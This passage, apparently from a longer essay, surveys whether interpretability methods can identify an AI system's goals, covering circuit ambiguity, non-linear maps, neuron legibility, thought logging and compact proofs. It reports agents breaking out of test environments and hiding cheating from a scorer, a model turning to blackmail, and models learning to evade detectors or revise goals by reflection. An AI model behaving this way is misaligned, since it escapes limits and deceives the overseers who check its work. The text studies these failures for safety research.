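The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether examining an agent's internals could help, as it could in the tea example. Suppose each agent is a program that stores its row of the table, and an investigator changes the stored value of coffee to 5. The maximiser switches to coffee, while the minimiser still chooses tea. This experiment identifies the mechanism, but the two programs differ mostly in sign convention, because both choose tea when their stored values are left alone. Programmers reverse the sign in the same way when they minimise a loss instead of maximising a score. The practical danger is that an investigator finds –1 stored beside tea and concludes that the agent is avoiding tea, without checking how the program uses the number.

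Internals can also rule out some of the absurd explanations. The Sokoban agent builds routes and revises them when one turns out to be blocked, so it is not just looking up a fixed move for each position. But a trained network has no marked boundary between its planner and its reward. Leela, the chess network, often rated a sacrifice as more likely to win and then played a safer move. This could mean that Leela pursues winning but has a bias towards caution, or that it pursues both winning and safety and balances them well. Both descriptions fit every move and every activation, as well as the finding that steering against caution recovers many of the lost solutions. To choose between them, a researcher has to make an assumption, such as that a chess engine's goal is whatever its estimate of the winner measures. The choice doesn't change predictions about the present network, but it does affect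 what people expect of a more capable successor, since they would expect greater skill to remove a bias towards caution but to serve a goal of safety.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can also disagree about which algorithm a network runs, even before they consider its goals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for the first without the second, then for the second without the first. The network was small enough for the team to try every possible circuit.

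They tested two common strategies. In the first, a researcher looks for a circuit that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, then works out which logical operation each unit performs. The team found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. In the second, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher replaces those units' activations with activations from a run on a different input, then checks that the output changes as it would if that step of the algorithm had been changed in the same way. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

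As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had a unique circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation to accept either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

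They discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, so several can be acceptable at once. This is reasonable for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, because all the explanations give the same answers on them. It is less reassuring for goals, because the worry is that explanations that have agreed so far will make different predictions in new situations.

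When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four operations. Language models do far more with one set of weights, which might leave each part open to fewer interpretations. Size alone doesn't seem to reduce the number of explanations much. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that their networks are toys, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

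### When the map does the work

The second strategy depends on a map between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations, but the definition of a match does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that without a restriction of this kind any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer has possible activations that would lead to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

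If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

The team showed that such maps can be trained in practice, as well as proved to exist. Their main test with language models used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models could not do the task at all. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only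 at about step 3,000. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in line with the model's ability.

A simplified example shows why restricting the map makes its success more informative. Suppose each of 20 sentences produces a single number inside the network, and the map must sort these numbers into two groups according to the order of the names. An unrestricted map can produce all $2^{20}$ groupings, about a million, so it can always give the right one. A map limited to a single cut-off, with either group above it, can produce only 40. If such a map gives the right grouping, the result is unlikely to be luck.

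Testing the map on new material also helps. The flexible map did badly on test sentences containing names absent from the map's own training data. Even so, Sutter and colleagues do not claim that linear maps are the right choice. They find it intuitive that a good map should track the model's ability, but cannot justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that these maps also contributed something. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear way.

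Together, the two results make it harder to establish a network's goal this way. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour maximises some reward function, so for any network one can write down an algorithm that uses a reward function and produces the same outputs. If the theorem's assumptions hold, researchers who allow unrestricted maps can then "find" that algorithm inside the network. They can claim to have discovered a goal only if they find it with a simple map chosen beforehand and check it in situations they didn't use to build the map. Von Oswald and colleagues came close to this standard with their small sequence predictors.

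### Whether networks are already legible

Choosing a map would be much easier if networks had natural parts that people could understand. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that they do. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for the opposite view, *superposition*. It holds that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If superposition is right, researchers have to untangle the network first, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and study the result instead of the original.

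Cammarata now thinks the field, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. Researchers could make sense of hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a well-known image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata had thought this stored the car for later layers to retrieve, but no later neuron retrieves it.

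Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs grew by small steps from one job to a related one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

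If Cammarata is right, researchers can use neurons as the units of explanation. This is the most restrictive map that Sutter and colleagues tried, so it leaves much less room for the map to supply the algorithm itself. Shone and Dunlap's audits, which found hidden behaviours by comparing neurons, also support this approach. But legible neurons would not remove all the ambiguity. Many of the competing explanations of the XOR network also assigned one simple operation to each neuron, yet they differed over which neurons mattered and what the operations were. Even when it is clear what a neuron detects, its effect on behaviour can be unclear. For example, only one of several "desperation" features led to blackmail. A list of everything a model's neurons detect would help investigators greatly, but it would not show which of those things the model acts to bring about.

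### The part that talks and the part that acts

Another objection is that a network may not have a single goal to find. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (September 2026) argued that the part of a current AI that talks to users does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. The talking part appears to want to obey, and apologises when it has not. Yudkowsky based this impression on using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought the attack on Hugging Face was consistent with it.

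Yudkowsky compares the part of a model that talks to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, passed on Berlin's reassurances and probably believed them. Berlin told him about the invasion only hours before it began. The Soviets would have been wrong to infer Germany's plans from Schulenburg's sincerity, because he neither made the decisions nor knew about them. Similarly, a friendly conversation with a model might be honest and still reveal little about what the model does as an agent.

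This would affect readings of a model's internals as much as interviews with it. An investigator who recorded activations while a model discussed its values might accurately read a process other than the one that guides its actions. Anthropic's unreleased research model, for example, usually carried on with its task even after saying it would not attack a real target.

There is also evidence that what a model says and what it does are connected. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved better on its tasks after Anthropic trained it on answers about its principles, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so after training on advice to users. These experiments show that changing what a model says can change what it does, but not that its words control its actions in any particular run. A gap between a model's words and actions also doesn't prove that the network contains two separate parts. The same weights produce both the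 conversation and the code, and one mechanism might respond differently to the two kinds of text. To test this, researchers could change the features behind a model's stated intentions while it works and see whether its actions change too.

In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) interprets the same attack in nearly the opposite way. About 1,200 agents broke out of their test environments, but only to complete the tasks they had been given, and they tried to hide their cheating from a scorer that did not exist. Fernández-Macías defines agency as the ability to originate one's own ends, and concludes that these agents had no goals of their own and that responsibility lies with the people who set the tasks. That may be right about responsibility, but there may still have been a learned goal to find inside the model, because a learned goal need not be one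 the system originated. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive a scorer, so whatever made them treat that as part of the job came from the model and would matter to anyone who gave it another task.

### Beliefs, desires and a log of thoughts

If there may be several processes and no labelled goal, investigators need a principle for deciding what goals a system has. The philosopher David Chalmers takes up this question in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), where he distinguishes three things that researchers might identify in a system's internals. A *concept* is something like "kill" or "humans". A *proposition* combines concepts into something that can be true or false. A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

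Most tools find concepts, but the same concepts can appear in opposite propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The words the lens showed in the blackmail scenario, such as "leverage" and "threat", were also only concepts. Identifying the right proposition is still not enough, because the model might believe it or have it as a goal, and a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is war.

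Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term challenge, which is to build a system that takes the full computational description of an AI and lists its important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Attitudes that are currently active would be in the activations, while lasting ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights. A log of activations alone would miss any goal that nothing had yet triggered.

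Two principles could connect the computation to the attitudes. Under the *information* principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, which probes measure. Under the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour, which researchers test by intervening. For goals, the standard version of the use principle is roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This leaves the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann exploited, because different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. A mouse that runs left might want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the right.

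Philosophers faced the same choice of evidence in discussing how to interpret a person from scratch. Donald Davidson let the interpreter use only behaviour. David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person, and Chalmers's proposal for AI is closer to Lewis's. The extra facts help with the mouse, because the second explanation fails if a probe and an intervention both show that the network represents the cheese on the left. Other explanations may still fit, however, and Chalmers notes that principles based on use often leave some meanings undecided.

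Existing methods are much better at identifying a network's beliefs than its desires. In one experiment, researchers found the layer of a language model that mattered most for the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then advised visitors to fly to Rome. But the edit was fragile. When asked which tower Rome has, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The method also handles only one statement at a time, and only statements researchers have already thought of. Nobody has an equally developed method for goals, although Chalmers suggests that researchers might start with sentences such as "My goal is that …".

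Chalmers does not assume that AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat has something like a goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees, and something like a belief about the current temperature. Words such as "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI, and researchers may need more exact categories. The question of whether a model *really* has a certain goal may have no answer until someone makes it more precise.

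### Proofs that cover every input

Even if investigators overcome these difficulties and correctly identify what a network is doing, they have watched it on only some inputs. The strongest available answer is a mathematical proof that covers all possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) develops such proofs for transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward part, trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers.

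One can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible input. If there are 64 possible numbers, that takes $64^4$ runs for lists of four, or about 17 million. For lists of ten it takes about $10^{18}$. Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. Suppose that the head gives larger numbers higher attention scores and copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number's score is higher than each of the others by at least $g$, its share of the attention is at least

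$$a_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

With four numbers and $g = 5$, this is $1/(1 + 3 \times 0.0067) \approx 0.98$. Suppose also that copying the largest number puts the right answer ahead by at least 10, and that copying any other number sets it back by at most 30. The right answer then wins by at least $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 30 = 9.2$. This simplified proof leaves out smaller terms and needs only two tables of $64^2 = 4{,}096$ entries each, one from the query-key circuit and one from the output-value circuit. The size of the tables doesn't depend on the length of the list.

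This saving weakens the guarantee. When two numbers in a list are close together, such as 40 and 41, the gap in their scores may be too small for the argument to work. The proof then has to count that list as a possible mistake, even if the network gets it right, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how such proofs can be used to test explanations. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee with less computation. This is one way to choose between competing explanations of the same network, because a wrong one should give a poor guarantee.

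Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was errors with no structure. An explanation describes the weights approximately, and the remaining differences look like noise. In practice these differences mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all push in the same direction. Ten errors of 0.1 can add up to 1, although with random signs they would typically come to about 0.3. In a deeper network, later layers can also magnify the errors of earlier ones. If each layer could at most double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024, making the guarantee useless. The alternative is to check more cases one at a time, but their number grows exponentially with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work may have to settle for arguments about typical cases. Even in these tiny networks, they could not shorten the output-value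 part of the proof much.

A proof about goals would face two further problems. First, it needs an exact definition of the right output for every input. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a reply is honest. Second, a high average accuracy can hide the cases that matter. If a proof guarantees 99.9% accuracy on 17 million inputs, the network might still do anything on about 17,000 of them, and those could include every input on which a model that rarely misbehaves does so.

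### After more training, or more thought

A proof about one set of weights also stops applying when the weights change. An audit of the early version of o3 would have found that the model's beliefs about its grader had a modest effect on whether it kept a promise. Reinforcement learning then made the effect much larger, and the early version might not have revealed how much it would grow. Training can also make inspection less reliable, because a model trained against a detector may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the tendency the detector was meant to find.

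Some alignment researchers think that a model could also revise its goals by thinking about them. An agent working on a long task has to check whether each step serves its purpose. The same habit could lead it to examine the purpose of the user's instruction, and why it follows instructions at all. Its training never stated the answer in words, so its conclusion would be hard to predict. It might also consider situations far outside its training, such as having great power, and work out what its values imply there. If it can keep notes, one such conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards without any change to its weights.

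Sceptics reply that thinking about a drive does not remove it. People can question why they get thirsty, but they cannot decide not to be thirsty. A model's drive to follow instructions may be just as persistent, since developers have put enormous effort into training it. The researchers who worry about reflection answer that hunger strikers still feel hunger, yet refuse food for an aim they adopted by reasoning. The disagreement is partly about words. If an agent concludes that it had misunderstood its goal, some people may say that its goal has changed, and others that it has learned what its goal was. Either way, an inspector who had recorded a disposition to follow instructions would have been right at the time but would not have foreseen what the agent did next.

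The weights determine how the agent will reason from any given starting point, but working out where a long chain of reasoning ends can take as much effort as running it. Chalmers points to an extreme form of this limit, the halting problem. No general method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Developers can let copies of an agent run for a long time, ask them about their aims and inspect them again along the way. That would provide evidence about the kinds of reflection the tests happened to prompt.

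### What an unreliable tool is good for

Difficulties like these led Neel Nanda to argue in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He was replying to a common argument, made in Amodei's essay, that only a model's internals can be trusted because it can fake its behaviour. Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead, but he doubted that current approaches to interpretability would ever give strong assurances about systems far more capable than people. The tools leave part of every network unexplained, and researchers have no good way to measure how much that part matters, so it is much easier to find a sign of deception than to establish that there is none.

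Nanda did not think testing behaviour would be reliable enough either. He still argued for using interpretability, because developers will need several imperfect safeguards and one that examines a network's internals can catch some of what the others miss. It can also help explain strange behaviour that people have already noticed, and make other tests more informative, for instance by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. For these uses, an account of the network's goals need not be complete or unique, as long as it is right more often than chance and people can check it in some other way.

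*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reached a similar position from a more optimistic starting point. Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability, expects networks to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Yet he wrote in August 2025 that the field had not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, analysing the model's internals had not helped anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

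Some later cases have gone better. For example, readings of Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to mistranslated training data. But Potts's approach to judging the risk a particular model poses is still useful. If a livelihood depended on that judgment, Potts would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
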